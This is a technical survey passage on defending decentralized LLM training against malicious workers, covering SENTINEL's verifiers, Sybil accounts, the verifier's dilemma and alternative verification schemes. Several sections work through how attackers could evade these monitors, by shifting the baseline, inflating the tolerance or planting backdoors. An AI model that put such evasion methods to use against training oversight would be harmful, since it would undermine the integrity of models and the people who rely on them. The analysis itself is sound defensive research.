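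Neither approach removes lasting differences between honest workers' data, and both still need an honest majority. Without one, the coordinator has to trust something besides the other workers. In Molodtsov and colleagues' method, the server tests each worker's gradient on a small set of trusted data. It gives more weight to gradients that lower the loss more, and none to those that raise it. The method requires only one reliably honest worker, which can be the server itself. Its convergence bound gets worse as the share of honest workers falls, because one term is proportional to the ratio of all workers to honest ones.

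Covenant-72B's verifier, which scores uploads by how much they improve the model, works on a similar principle. This is practical because workers upload only about once every 20 minutes. In a pipeline, a worker's parameter gradient covers just one stage, and testing it would mean running text through the whole model. The trusted data also needs to resemble the training data. Molodtsov and colleagues tested their method on photographs, heart recordings and a ranking task, but not on training a large language model.

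Even if every other worker were honest, the method would also reward a gradient that strengthens a backdoor, as long as that gradient lowers the loss on the trusted data.

### SENTINEL against attackers who act together

Dolatabadi and colleagues first assumed that attackers don't collude, then relaxed the assumption. In their main tests, two of the eight workers at each open stage were malicious, but only a quarter of the attackers, or six workers across the grid, were active at the same time. The share was lower in some other tests, at 20 percent with the 4-billion-parameter model and 15 percent in SWARM.

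Dolatabadi and colleagues varied the share of attackers who acted together, with three of eight workers malicious at each open stage (37.5 percent). Detection held up until about 60 percent of the attackers cooperated. Above that level, the verifiers flagged many more honest workers.

The false alarms increased when an average stage had 1.8 attackers (60% of three) and more than three quarters of its workers were still behaving honestly.

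The structure of the grid may explain this. If 22.5 percent of the workers at each of the 13 open stages are attacking, the chance that a row contains no active attacker is 0.775 to the power of 13, or about 4 percent, so almost every row carries a false signal somewhere. With six attackers on the whole grid, nearly half of the rows have none. At the higher attack rate, errors too small to flag at one stage therefore have many more chances to grow and cause an honest worker at a later stage to be blamed.

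More false alarms don't necessarily ruin the run. In the mixed test on C4, all the attackers started at once and the final loss was still close to normal. However, the verifiers took an average of 78 steps to ban them, compared with 6.5 for workers who sent zeros. Some of the attacks in the mixture are hard to detect, but the attackers' positions may also have contributed to the delay. After an activation is flagged, later verifiers don't judge the rest of the row, so an attacker can go unnoticed for as long as an accomplice earlier in the row keeps getting flagged.

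"Collusion" in these tests mostly means that the attackers start at the same time. The 60 percent test uses a variant of the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. The original attackers all send the same shift, but in this variant each attacker sends random noise of a plausible size, and noise from several workers partly cancels out. The attackers who imitated SENTINEL's baseline came closer to real coordination, because they drifted towards a predetermined target. SENTINEL caught all of them, but only a quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious in that test.

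SENTINEL also leaves an opening when more than half of the workers at a stage look suspicious at once, because it then lets every signal pass and enter the baseline. Five of eight workers could trigger this rule deliberately by attacking together, and three could do so if the verifier happened to flag two honest workers in the same step. In the published pseudocode, the rule doesn't cancel the violations that the verifier has just counted, so a lasting change in training could get both honest and malicious workers banned. According to the paper's text, however, training continues normally. A coordinator who adopts the rule should check which behaviour the code implements.

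### How often random placement gives an honest majority

To get the honest majority that SENTINEL needs at every stage, the coordinator can assign workers to stages at random and hope that the attackers end up spread out. Lemma 3.2 in the SENTINEL paper says how many attackers this can handle. With p stages, d replicas at each and an acceptable risk ε of losing the majority anywhere, the number of malicious workers b must satisfy

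b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε)).

For the grid in the main tests, d is 8 and p is 16. At a risk of 5 percent, the first term is 64 and the second is about 77, so b can be at most −13. The lemma therefore guarantees nothing, even with a single attacker. For the lemma to guarantee tolerance of 25 percent malicious workers at the same risk, the grid would need about 47 replicas per stage, or 752 workers in total.

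The lemma is stricter than necessary because its proof uses a general inequality that is loose for small groups. Counting the possible placements directly gives the actual chances. A stage of eight workers loses its honest majority when at least four of them are malicious.

| Malicious workers out of 128 | Chance that a given stage loses its honest majority | Chance that at least one of 16 stages does |
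|---|---|---|
| 8 (6%) | 0.04% | 0.7% |
| 12 (9%) | 0.3% | 4% |
| 16 (12.5%) | 0.9% | 13% |
| 24 (19%) | 4% | 53% |
| 32 (25%) | 10.7% | 91% |

With 32 attackers, the probability for at least one stage would be 84 percent if the 16 stages were independent. The exact figure is higher because the number of attackers is fixed, so when one stage gets few of them, more are left for the others.

At a risk of 5 percent, the grid can therefore tolerate 12 malicious workers, or 9 percent of the total. This is more than the lemma suggests but far below the 25 percent in SENTINEL's main tests. Those tests placed exactly two attackers at each open stage, which avoided the problem. If 32 attackers were placed at random across all 16 stages, the chance of exactly two at each would be about one in ten million. The tests show how SENTINEL performs once the honest majority exists, but a coordinator has to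 work out separately how likely that is.

More replicas help considerably. By direct calculation, 25 replicas per stage (400 workers in total) would be enough to tolerate 25 percent malicious workers at a 5 percent risk. An odd number of replicas is slightly better than the next even number, because a tie already breaks the assumption.

Reassigning workers during the run makes it harder to plant a backdoor in one stage, but it also gives cooperating attackers more chances to be assigned to the same stage. With 12 malicious workers, each reshuffle has a 4 percent chance of leaving some stage without an honest majority, so the chance of this happening at least once in 16 reshuffles is about even. The loss might last only until the next reshuffle, but by then the attackers could have distorted the baseline or the weights.

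### One person with many accounts

These calculations assume a fixed number of malicious workers. In an open run, one person can increase that number by registering more accounts, which researchers call Sybil identities. If 96 workers are honest, an attacker with 32 accounts controls 25 percent of the workers, and one with 96 accounts controls half. A defence that tolerates 25 percent malicious workers therefore offers little protection unless something limits how many accounts each person can have.

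Random placement also becomes weaker. Suppose the coordinator assigns each new account to one of 16 stages at random, and an attacker wants to match the eight honest workers at a particular stage. The attacker would need about 128 registrations on average to get eight accounts there, and could abandon the other 120. If registration is free and automatic, the extra registrations cause only a short delay.

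Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested how Sybil identities affect robust aggregation. They simulated ten hospitals training a model to predict patient deaths, with an attacker who registered extra, fake hospitals. The median and two other robust methods worked while the fake hospitals were a minority. All three failed when half of the participants were fake and trained on real records with the outcomes reversed.

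FoolsGold, a defence against Sybils, reduces the influence of participants whose updates are too similar. In the same tests, it stopped fake hospitals that sent similar updates but not those that varied them. It would probably suit decentralized training of a language model even less, because honest workers who draw text from one shared pool will send similar gradients, whereas hospitals with different patients should send different updates.

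### Limiting the number of accounts

A coordinator can instead make additional accounts difficult or expensive to obtain. The main options differ in who pays and who gets shut out.

| Measure | Cost | Whom it excludes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Checking documents; participants give up anonymity | People without accepted documents | Stolen or borrowed identities; real members who cheat |
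| Deposits | Money locked up during the run | People without spare money | Wealthy attackers; cheating that nobody detects |
| Proof of computation | Computing time spent on tests | Owners of slow machines | Rented hardware; one machine that answers for many accounts |
| Reputation | Time before a newcomer gains full influence | Newcomers and occasional contributors | Patient attackers; harmful work that earns good scores |

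Identity checks have the most direct evidence. In Tertulino and colleagues' system, a trusted authority issues a digital credential to each real hospital, and a program on a blockchain admits updates only from hospitals that have one. The program rejected every unauthorized update, and the model performed as well as it did without an attack, even when 60 percent of the identities were fake. The checks added about 1 percent to training time on a local machine. Fees would make training impractical on a main public blockchain, but they would be affordable on a network that bundles transactions.

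The credentials did not protect against real hospitals that reversed their own labels. Taking the median of the admitted updates protected against both problems, because the identity check kept attackers in the minority and the median limited their influence. This defence depends on the issuer being honest and keeping its signing key secure. It also suits hospitals unusually well because public authorities already license them, while no similar register exists for people with a spare graphics card. A coordinator could ask those people for passports, but would lose the ones who want to stay anonymous, and an attacker could still pay others to register.

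With deposits, each account puts up money that it forfeits if the coordinator catches it cheating. An attacker matching 96 honest workers at $100 per account would need $9,600. If nobody detected the attack, the attacker would get it all back and lose only the interest, about $40 for a month at 5 percent a year. Deposits therefore deter only the attacks that another defence can detect. They also make false alarms more serious, since honest workers banned by mistake, like the seven in SENTINEL's mixed test on C4, would lose their money.

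Proof of computation requires every account to show that it has real hardware. Gorbunov and colleagues propose such a test for entry in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2022). The test ties an attacker's share of the run to their share of the computing power, but computing power is easy to rent. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a price of $1.21 an hour for a worker in a 4-billion-parameter run. At that price, matching eight honest workers at one stage would cost about $10 an hour, and matching 96 across the run would cost about $116 an hour. In a run like Covenant-72B, where each machine costs around $50 an hour, ten accounts with separate machines would cost about $500 an hour.

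The tests also have to run at the same time. One 2026 system verifies hardware with a benchmark that takes about 10 seconds. If the coordinator tested accounts one after another, a single machine could pass the benchmark for up to 360 accounts in an hour.

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to limit Sybils mainly through reputation. After each training round, at least three evaluators test whether a worker's update improves the model on a public set of examples, and their majority verdict raises or lowers the worker's reputation score. New accounts start at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and can't coordinate aggregation or take part in important votes for their first 100 cycles. Accounts whose votes are suspiciously similar lose reputation.

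Jia and colleagues compared ways of weighting votes on whether to accept a new version of the model. Under attack from 300 Sybil accounts, weighting votes by reputation gave the right result 84.2 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for computing power (proof of work) and 47.6 percent for money deposited (proof of stake). The last two figures must depend on how much computing power and money the simulated attacker had, so the ranking may not hold against an attacker with more or less of either.

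The protection is weaker when the system combines updates. It weights each update by the sender's reputation and amount of data, so a new account with a score of 0.5 has at least half the influence of an established worker with the same amount of data. Earlier evidence also loses 5 percent of its weight each round, so scores change quickly. By the published formula, 20 good rounds would raise a new account from 0.5 to about 0.97. If the account then started sending harmful updates and the evaluators recognized every one, its score would take about ten rounds to fall back to 0.5. Tertulino and colleagues make the same criticism of reputation in general, that a patient attacker can build it up before attacking while honest newcomers start without any.

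Jia and colleagues designed their scoring for tasks with clear right answers, such as image classification, and say that open-ended text would need a different way of judging updates. A worker who planted a backdoor while improving the model on ordinary examples would still gain reputation. The reliability of the scores also depends on the evaluators, who can collude with the workers they judge.

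## Attacks on the verifiers

Adding a verifier to a run moves some of the trust from the workers to the machine that checks them, so an attacker may attack the verifier too. They might break into it, bribe its operator, gradually shift the baseline it compares signals with, or cause it to ban honest workers and dismiss real alarms. Even without an attacker, an operator may stop doing the checks because they cost money and rarely find anything.

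### What a dishonest verifier can do

In SENTINEL's grid, a verifier has more power than any worker. It reads every signal that crosses between two stages, keeps the baselines, decides which workers to ban and can replace activation gradients before they reach the workers. An attacker who controls a verifier can ban honest workers or let an accomplice send anything. The attacker can also copy the activations and try to reconstruct the training text from them.

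A verifier's power to replace gradients is the easiest to abuse unnoticed. SENTINEL hides its substitutions from the workers, so an honest worker can't tell a legitimate substitution from tampering, and a dishonest verifier could send altered gradients to one stage for the whole run.

Signatures would make such tampering traceable. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking answers from language models that run on untrusted machines. Each worker signs a short code computed from its intermediate result, and the machine that relays the result signs the same code. If the next worker receives something different, the signatures show who changed it. For SENTINEL, the verifiers would also have to log every legitimate substitution, and someone other than the verifiers would have to read the log.

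Bribing a verifier could be cheap. Dolatabadi and colleagues put the price of renting one at about 15 cents an hour, which comes to $111 a month. If volunteers ran verifiers for roughly that payment, an attacker could double what one volunteer earns from it for another $111 a month. By comparison, renting eight workers to match the honest ones at a single stage would cost about $7,000 a month.

### How far attackers can shift the baseline

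SENTINEL's baseline is a running average of what the workers send, so malicious workers help to set the standard they have to meet. A model with a single number shows how much this helps them. Suppose that honest workers always send 0, a share γ of the workers at a stage sends ε, and the verifier accepts anything within a distance τ of the baseline. If the attackers keep sending ε, the average settles at γε. Their distance from it is then ε − γε, so they pass if

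ε ≤ τ / (1 − γ).

With three malicious workers out of eight, γ is 0.375 and the limit is 1.6τ. Against a baseline that stayed at 0, it would be τ. (The attackers have to approach the limit gradually, because at the start anything beyond τ raises an alarm.)

| Malicious workers out of 8 | Largest value that passes | Honest workers' distance from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14τ | 0.14τ |
| 2 | 1.33τ | 0.33τ |
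| 3 | 1.60τ | 0.60τ |
| 4 | 2.00τ | 1.00τ |
| 5 | 2.67τ | 1.67τ |

As long as most workers are honest, the attackers stay below 2τ and the honest workers stay within the tolerance. With five attackers, the verifier starts to reject the honest workers and accept the malicious ones. Because it leaves rejected signals out of the average, the honest workers no longer influence the baseline, which moves to the attackers' value.

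The SENTINEL paper's formula, τ/(L(1 + γ)), gives 0.73τ for three attackers when L is 1. The attackers in this model exceed that by a factor of 2.2, which confirms that the formula isn't an upper limit on undetected alterations.

### A tolerance that the attackers help to set

The limit of 1.6τ holds only while τ is fixed, but SENTINEL calculates its tolerance from the distances it accepted over the last 100 steps, including the attackers'.

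In the model with three attackers, the honest workers are at a distance of 0.375ε from the baseline and the attackers at 0.625ε. The attackers supply 37.5 percent of the accepted distances. The median is therefore an honest distance, but the upper quartile is a malicious one, and the spread between the quartiles is 0.25ε. With a multiplier of 1.5, the verifier accepts distances up to

0.375ε + 1.5 × 0.25ε = 0.75ε.

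The attackers need only 0.625ε, so they pass for any ε. The tolerance grows in proportion to the attack, so an honest majority no longer puts a fixed limit on the shift.

A group smaller than a quarter of the stage can't control the quartiles in this way. But even a single attacker's accepted signals can widen the range, because SENTINEL adjusts the multiplier to cover nearly all the distances it has accepted.

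The real system is harder to fool than this model because honest signals vary, each signal contains many numbers, and an attacker has to satisfy four measures at once. The calculation identifies a weakness that a coordinator should test for, but it doesn't prove that the attack would work against SENTINEL.

The coordinator can restore a limit by capping how far the tolerance may rise above its value at the end of the warm-up, or by calculating the tolerance only from workers it controls. But normal distances change during training, so a tight cap would eventually cause false alarms. If the coordinator controls one worker per stage, it gets only 100 distances in 100 steps instead of 800, which makes the estimate less precise.

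Researchers in network security met this problem much earlier. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that learned the normal pattern of traffic on a large network and flagged departures from it. Attackers who added moderate amounts of extra traffic while the detector was learning had a much better chance of hiding a later attack. In one version, they increased the extra traffic slowly over several weeks. As a defence, the researchers replaced ordinary averages with robust statistics, which are less sensitive to a minority of extreme values.

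*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) analyses a detector very similar to the one-number model. The detector accepts points within a fixed radius of a running average. An attacker who controls all the incoming data can move that average as far as they like, given enough time. An attacker who controls a share ν of the data can, on average, move it by at most ν/(1 − ν) times the radius. For ν = 0.375 this is 0.6, which matches the shift in the table above. Their limit also depends on the radius staying fixed.

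### SENTINEL's test against attackers who knew the method

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested attackers who understood the baseline. The attackers kept their own running average, with the same weights as the verifier's, and sent signals based on an older copy of it, shifted towards a chosen target and with noise added. A quarter of the workers at each open stage were malicious. Without verification, the final loss was about 7.78, whether the attackers falsified activations or activation gradients. With SENTINEL, it was 3.835 for activations and 3.818 for activation gradients, close to the normal 3.82. The verifiers banned every attacker and no honest workers.

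According to the paper, the attackers' average is only part of the true average, so they can't move it far enough when there is an honest majority. A second reason may be that an honest activation depends on its text and is normally some distance from the average, so a signal that imitates the average may look unusual because it is too close. The attack was also far from subtle, since it caused a loss of 7.78, the same as when workers sent random activations.

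The test therefore rules out one straightforward way of exploiting knowledge of the method. The attackers didn't adjust their signals to the verifier's tolerance, try to widen it, or try to get honest workers banned. The test also used the settings of the main experiments, in which only a quarter of the malicious workers were active at once, or about 6 percent of the workers at an open stage. In the one-number model, that share raises the limit from τ to only 1.07τ. Measuring how much a group can shift the baseline would require more attackers working together for longer.

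### Getting honest workers banned

Some attackers may want the verifiers to raise an alarm, as long as honest workers get the blame. Each wrongful ban takes computing power away from the run and increases the attackers' share of the stage.

The one-number model shows how a minority could cause this. Three attackers out of eight push the baseline 0.6τ away from the honest workers, which leaves the honest workers only 0.4τ for ordinary scatter. Suppose honest signals follow a normal distribution and τ is fixed so that one honest signal in 10,000 raises a false alarm when nobody is attacking. With the shifted baseline, about 6 percent of honest signals raise one. In about 80 steps, an honest worker would collect the five violations that lead to a ban. SENTINEL forgives a violation after 100 consecutive clean steps, but at this rate such a streak would almost never happen.

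In the SWARM version of SENTINEL, a compromised trainer could do the same thing more directly. Trainers pool their violation counts in a shared table. A trainer that finds a signal suspicious adds one to the worker's count, and whichever trainer takes the count past the limit marks the worker as banned. The published pseudocode attaches no evidence to these reports, so one trainer could ban any worker by reporting it repeatedly. Pooling is still useful because each trainer sees only some of a worker's signals, so the coordinator could keep it but require reports from several trainers before a ban.

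A stronger protection is to repeat the computation before banning anyone. The verifier already has the suspect's input, so a trusted worker with the same stage can recompute the signal. This would add little work when nobody is attacking. For each of the four measures, SENTINEL's target in the main tests was one false alarm per 10,000 activations and one per 1,000 activation gradients. A training step involves 120 messages of each kind, so the four measures together would raise at most about half a false alarm per step. Repeating one worker's computation every other step would add less than half a percent to the work of 128 workers. An attack would set off more alarms, but the extra computation needed to investigate them would be worthwhile.

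### When most of a stage looks suspicious

SENTINEL's verifier ignores its alarms when it flags more than half of the workers in a stage at once. Without this rule, it could ban a whole stage of honest workers, because the signals it checks also shift naturally as the data and the model's behaviour change during training.

Dolatabadi and colleagues base the rule on the assumption that most workers are honest. If fewer than half are malicious, the attackers can't supply more than half of the alarms themselves. They accept that a coordinated attack by a majority would be indistinguishable from a natural change, and leave that case outside the threat model.

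This reasoning leaves out false alarms, which could change the outcome when three of the eight workers are attackers. At the 6 percent false alarm rate from the example above, at least two of the five honest workers would look suspicious in about 3 percent of steps.

Bans also change how many attackers make a majority, because the rule counts only the workers who remain. If a verifier wrongly bans three honest workers at a stage of eight, three attackers are a majority of the remaining five. A coordinator should replace banned workers quickly, or require a fixed number of alarms from workers it trusts.

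Keeping a trusted pipeline running after the warm-up would be a better way to tell attacks from natural changes. A change is probably natural if the trusted worker's signals have also moved away from the baseline, while an attack is more likely if only the other workers' signals have moved. The comparison works best in a fixed grid, where the trusted worker receives its input from other trusted workers.

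### The verifier's dilemma

Checking costs money, and when cheating is rare, a verifier who approves everything without checking is nearly always right. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma. Suppose a verifier earns $1 per check and spends 60 cents on the computation. If one update in 1,000 is false, a lazy verifier saves the 60 cents and is still right 99.9 percent of the time. To make checking worthwhile, the fine for approving a false update would have to exceed $600, even if someone else discovered every mistake. Successful deterrence makes the problem worse, because if only one update in 100,000 is false, the fine has to exceed $60,000.

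VeriLLM requires verifiers to provide evidence that they ran the model. A verifier runs the model on the text, computes a short code from all its intermediate results and publishes the code. A random draw held after publication determines which of those results it has to reveal. A program on a blockchain compares the revealed numbers with those of the original worker, allowing for small rounding differences. A verifier whose numbers are too far off loses its deposit, and one that skipped the computation has no numbers to reveal. Workers also receive checks and ordinary requests in the same format, so they can't easily take more care with one than the other.

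A coordinator can also plant errors. If it falsifies one update in 50, a fine of just over $30 makes checking worthwhile in the example above. The planted errors must resemble real attacks, or verifiers will learn to recognize them. The coordinator must also keep these errors out of the model.

Both remedies work against verifiers who want to save money. A verifier colluding with a cheating participant can still copy that participant's intermediate results, or recognize and report a planted error, and then approve the participant's own false update.

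### Why SENTINEL's verifiers belong to the coordinator

SENTINEL largely avoids the dilemma because the coordinator runs the verifiers. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that this is affordable. In a system like SWARM, the trainers already handle every signal, and checking the signals doesn't require a graphics processor. Eight trainers fit on one machine that rents for $1.23 an hour, so 32 trainers cost about $5 an hour, compared with about $155 for 128 workers for a 4-billion-parameter model. They add that the coordinator would want to control the trainers in any case, because an untrusted trainer could leak or poison the data.

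This makes sense for a company that runs its own project, but it gives a few machines a great deal of power. In the SWARM test, the 32 trainers ran on four rented machines, so an attacker who broke into one machine would have controlled a quarter of the verifiers. All the machines came from the same cloud provider, and a stolen administrator password might have exposed the rest.

Contributors also have to trust the coordinator. They can't check whether a ban was justified, and a dishonest coordinator could ban contributors to avoid paying them. Publishing signed records of each accusation, with enough data for others to repeat the computation, would give contributors some protection, but it would also reveal more of the training data and the model.

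### Alternatives to a trusted verifier

Several designs reduce the need to trust the coordinator's verifiers. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022), randomly chosen workers check one another. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) settles disagreements between workers who have done the same computation. VeriLLM draws a new committee of verifiers when someone contests a verdict, and attested hardware relies on protections built into the processor.

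| Approach | Who must be honest | Cost of checking | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's verifiers (Dolatabadi and colleagues) | The coordinator, and most workers at each stage | About 3% of the price of the workers | Simulations with up to 256 workers; a test on 128 rented machines |
| Random validators (Gorbunov and colleagues) | More than half of the participants | Up to an eighth of the computing power | Tests on up to 64 machines, with data parallelism |
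| Dispute resolution (Verde) | One worker in each group that repeats a computation, and the referee | At least twice the computation | Designed for training and inference |
| New committees (Wang and colleagues) | More than half of all verifiers | About 1% of the original work per check, for inference | None; built for inference |
| Attested hardware | The manufacturer; the machine's owner must also be unable to break the protection | Suitable processors, and some loss of speed | Mainly inference |

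### Random checks by other workers

Gorbunov and colleagues designed their system for data parallelism on public data. A published number determines which examples each worker must use, so anyone can repeat a worker's computation. The workers first publish a hash of their gradients, a short code that changes if the gradient does. They then combine the gradients using robust aggregation that limits how much each one can shift the result. After the step, a random draw picks a few validators and assigns each of them one worker to check. Each validator repeats its assigned worker's computation and compares the hashes while the others go on to the next step.

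Attackers must not be able to predict or influence the draw, so each worker chooses a random number and publishes a hash of it. Once all the hashes have been published, the workers reveal their numbers and combine them. Nobody can change their number after seeing the others, and the group can ban anyone who refuses to reveal theirs.

A worker who accuses another risks being banned, which discourages false reports. After an accusation, all the other workers repeat the disputed computation. They ban the accused worker if the gradient was false and the accuser if it was correct.

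Some offences leave no proof, such as failing to send data to one particular worker. The victim can remove the offender without evidence but must also leave the run. Gorbunov and colleagues point out that malicious workers who abuse this rule only reduce their own share of the group. That is true as long as they are a minority, but the run could still lose most of its computing power. If seven of 16 workers were attackers, each could remove one honest worker this way, leaving only two workers in the run.

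In the tests, 7 of 16 workers were malicious and began attacking an image classifier after 1,000 steps. The others usually banned them all within 150 steps. One validator per step was enough against every attack except the one from *A Little Is Enough*, which required two validators, an eighth of the computing power. When 31 of the 64 machines training ALBERT-large, a small language model, were malicious, the system banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal course. That test covered two kinds of attack, with one run of each.

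As with the other sampling schemes, an attacker who rarely interferes is hard to catch. With one validator per step and 9 honest workers among 16, an honest validator checks a given attacker about once every 27 steps. An attacker who sends a single false gradient would escape detection about 96 percent of the time, and only robust aggregation would then limit the damage.

The design also leaves the verifier's dilemma partly unsolved. A malicious validator can approve an accomplice without penalty, and the basic procedure doesn't require an honest but lazy validator to prove that it did the work. The rounding problem that affects duplicated computation also affects hash comparison. The tests on ALBERT-large used 16 machines, all with the same kind of graphics processor.

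To check a suspect in a pipeline, a validator would need the suspect's stage and the signals that entered it. Dolatabadi and colleagues also object that random sampling is too slow in a pipeline, since some attacks damage training within a few steps. In data parallelism, robust aggregation gives validators time, but it can't be applied to activations in the same way.

### The entry test for newcomers

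The basic system of Gorbunov and colleagues starts with a fixed list of workers, which can only shrink. The entry test mentioned earlier lets others join. A newcomer computes gradients and publishes their hashes, but the group doesn't use these gradients to update the model. The newcomer becomes a full member once randomly chosen validators have approved a set number of its gradients, T. A single missing or false hash gets a worker banned, both before and after admission.

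Under this test, an attacker with one machine does better to support one account properly than to divide the machine among several. Suppose T is 10 and the attacker computes honestly for account A half of the time and for account B the other half. Each account then has a 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent, chance of passing all ten checks.

The test length T also has to be long enough for training to recover from an attack before a banned attacker can return. Gorbunov and colleagues estimate that a test lasting a tenth of the run would be more than three times as long as the longest recovery in their main experiments. To stop newcomers from overwhelming the validators, the group tests at most one newcomer for every two trusted members at a time, and the rest wait in a queue.

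The paper acknowledges several limits. Attackers chosen to validate one another can skip the work and spend the saved computing power on more accounts, so they can gain a majority with slightly less than half of the total computing power. A banned attacker can always return under a new name by doing the honest work again. The entry test lacks the formal guarantees that cover the fixed group, and the experiments don't include newcomers. The test also checks only for honest computation, so a participant who plans to attack later can pass by behaving well.

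### Dispute resolution with one honest worker

Verde, from researchers at Gensyn and elsewhere, has several workers carry out the same computation. If they agree, the client accepts the result. If they disagree, a referee compares hashes of the model that the workers saved during training, and narrows the disagreement down to the first training step where they differ. In a run of a million steps, halving the interval each time would take about 20 comparisons. The referee then compares the individual operations within that step, such as matrix multiplications, and repeats only the first one that differs.

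The referee in Verde does very little work. The client gets the correct result if the referee and at least one of the workers are honest. Wang and colleagues describe Verde and similar systems as implicitly assuming an honest majority, but Verde's actual requirement is much weaker.

In a decentralized run, repeating a computation exposes a false result only if at least one of the workers doing it is honest. If two randomly chosen workers do each piece of work and a quarter of all workers are malicious, both are malicious in about one pair in 16. Those pairs can agree on a false result without raising a dispute. A third worker would reduce the share of entirely malicious groups to about one in 64, but would require three times as much computation as doing each piece of work once.

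Verde includes a library that fixes the order of arithmetic operations to prevent false disputes caused by rounding. Verde was designed for training as well as inference, but the open runs described earlier relied on other checks. The time a dispute takes would be a problem in a pipeline. If training continues during the dispute, later updates depend on the disputed one, and the coordinator may have to return to an older copy of the model.

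### New committees of verifiers

VeriLLM draws small committees at random from all the verifiers. A small committee can have a malicious majority even when most verifiers are honest. If 30 of 100 verifiers are malicious, a random committee of five has a malicious majority about 16 percent of the time.

A worker can therefore contest a verdict, and a newly drawn committee checks the result again. Wang and colleagues argue from game theory that one appeal is enough. They set rewards and penalties so that only an honest worker gains by appealing, and conclude that voting honestly is then the only stable choice for verifiers. So the system needs an honest majority among all verifiers, but not in every committee.

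This argument is strongest for participants who want to earn as much as possible, because someone who wants to sabotage a model may be willing to lose a deposit. The appeal also protects honest workers whom a bad committee has rejected, but a cheat who was wrongly approved has no reason to appeal.

VeriLLM's method of checking answers would save little time if applied to training. Like TOPLOC, VeriLLM saves time by processing all the tokens of a finished answer at once. A training step already processes all its tokens at once, so repeating the step takes about as long as the original. The method would therefore fit the generated answers in shared reinforcement learning much better than the gradients in pretraining. Even for generated answers, the saving depends on the length of the prompt. Wang and colleagues estimate that a check takes about 1 percent of the original work, using a formula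 that divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and answer. The formula gives 1 percent only when the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt, and it gives 50 percent when the two are equally long.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't normally read or change. They can also sign a statement identifying that program, which is called attestation. A coordinator could use attestation to admit only workers with unmodified software, and contributors could use it to confirm that the coordinator's verifiers run the published code.

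Wang and colleagues list several projects that use such hardware for inference. They object that it requires trust in the manufacturers and is vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as the timing of memory access. The hardware is even harder to protect in decentralized training, because a potential attacker owns the machine and can open it.

TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, exploits this kind of physical access. With less than $1,000 of equipment, researchers read the memory traffic of recent Intel and AMD servers and recovered keys used to sign the statements. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look protected, and the researchers showed that this also undermines the protected mode of Nvidia's AI processors. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German research centre, published StackWarp, a flaw in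 AMD processors that attackers can exploit without physical access. It lets someone who controls the host system interfere with a program inside the protected area. AMD issued updates, but a coordinator would have to verify that every contributor had installed them.

Attestation is therefore more useful for verifiers in a guarded data centre than for workers in strangers' homes. Requiring it of workers would also exclude many contributors, since Nvidia's consumer graphics cards lack the protected mode. Attestation confirms only which program is running, so a worker with intact protection can still train on poisoned data, and workers' signals can still shift an attested verifier's baseline.

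## Participants who want pay, private data or the model

Some dishonest participants want pay for work they didn't do, and others want to read private training text or keep a copy of the finished weights. These participants benefit when the run goes well, so a defence that looks for attempts to damage the model may never notice them. For example, a worker can save every activation it receives while computing everything correctly, and so never raise an alarm.

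### Free-riding, copying and inflated credit

In a run like Covenant-72B, the easiest way to free-ride is to download another worker's upload and resubmit it. Other participants do real work but claim too much credit for it. They might submit it from two accounts, or overstate how many samples they processed, as a worker could in Agora. Robust aggregation doesn't help, because a copied update looks like an honest one. This does little harm to the model, but the coordinator pays twice for the same work.

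*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, the scoring system that Covenant-72B later used. The team first used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token. Anyone could register, and workers could change the training software freely. Gauntlet therefore pays for results and doesn't check whether a worker followed a set procedure. A worker who finds a way to process more text in the same time should earn more.

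The verifiers, which Bittensor calls validators, start with quick checks. An upload must arrive within a set time window and have the right format. The worker also sends two values from each block of its weights, and the validator computes

sync score = average difference from the validator's own values / learning rate.

Each update in this run moved weights up or down by the learning rate, so the score roughly estimates how many steps out of date the worker's copy is. A score above 3 fails the check. Each failure cuts part of the worker's score by a quarter, so five failures in a row leave 24 percent of that part.

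The main test takes more computing, and validators in the 1.2-billion-parameter run could apply it to only five workers per round. The validator applies a worker's upload to its own copy of the model and measures how much the loss falls on random text. These measurements varied widely from round to round, but the ranking of workers within a round was more reliable. Gauntlet therefore treats each round as a match between the tested workers and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

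To catch copying, the validator repeats the measurement on the text it assigned to that worker. The result is +1 if the upload helps more on the assigned text than on random text, and −1 if it helps less. Gauntlet keeps a running average, μ, of these results. Workers who train on their assigned text should mostly get +1. A copied upload comes from training on someone else's text, so +1 and −1 are about equally likely and μ stays near zero.

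A worker's score is μ multiplied by its rating. Gauntlet sets pay by subtracting the lowest score from every score, squaring the results and dividing the money in proportion to the squares. If three workers have scores of 20, 10 and 0, they receive 80, 20 and 0 percent. The squaring should encourage participants to run one strong account instead of several weak ones. Gauntlet also averages the uploads of the 15 highest-scoring workers into the model, with equal weight.

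### Abuse that the scoring can miss

Squaring doesn't discourage duplicates, because a duplicate is as strong as the original. The test on assigned text should catch a simple duplicate, since the second account is assigned different text. But a participant could train once on both accounts' text and submit nearly the same result from each. Both uploads would probably pass, and each would look like the work of someone who had processed twice as much text. In simulations by Lidin and colleagues, a worker that processed 800,000 tokens per round clearly outranked one that processed 400,000. The simulations also included a worker that had fallen behind, but they didn't test copying or duplication.

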